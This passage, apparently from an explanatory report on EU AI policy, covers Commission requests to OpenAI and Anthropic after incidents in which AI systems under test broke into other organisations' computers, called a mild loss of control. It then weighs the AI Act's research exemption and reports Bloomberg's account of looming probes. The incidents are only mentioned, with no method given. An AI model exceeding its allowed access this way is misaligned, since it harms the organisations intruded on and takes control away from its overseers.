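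The incidents partly vindicated the catastrophic-risk groups. Loss of control had been their most speculative concern in 2021, and five years later a regulator was asking two companies about a mild form of it. The incidents also explain the Commission's priorities at least as well as any official's links to EA do, since a regulator of any background would have had to respond when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers.

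Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the tests because it exempts research and development. The opposing view is that a developer must assess risks throughout a model's life, including while it is still testing the model. The Code, which both companies signed, supports this view because it treats evaluation as integral to "the entire model lifecycle". But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a court might have to decide how far the exemption goes.

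On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation of either company. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.
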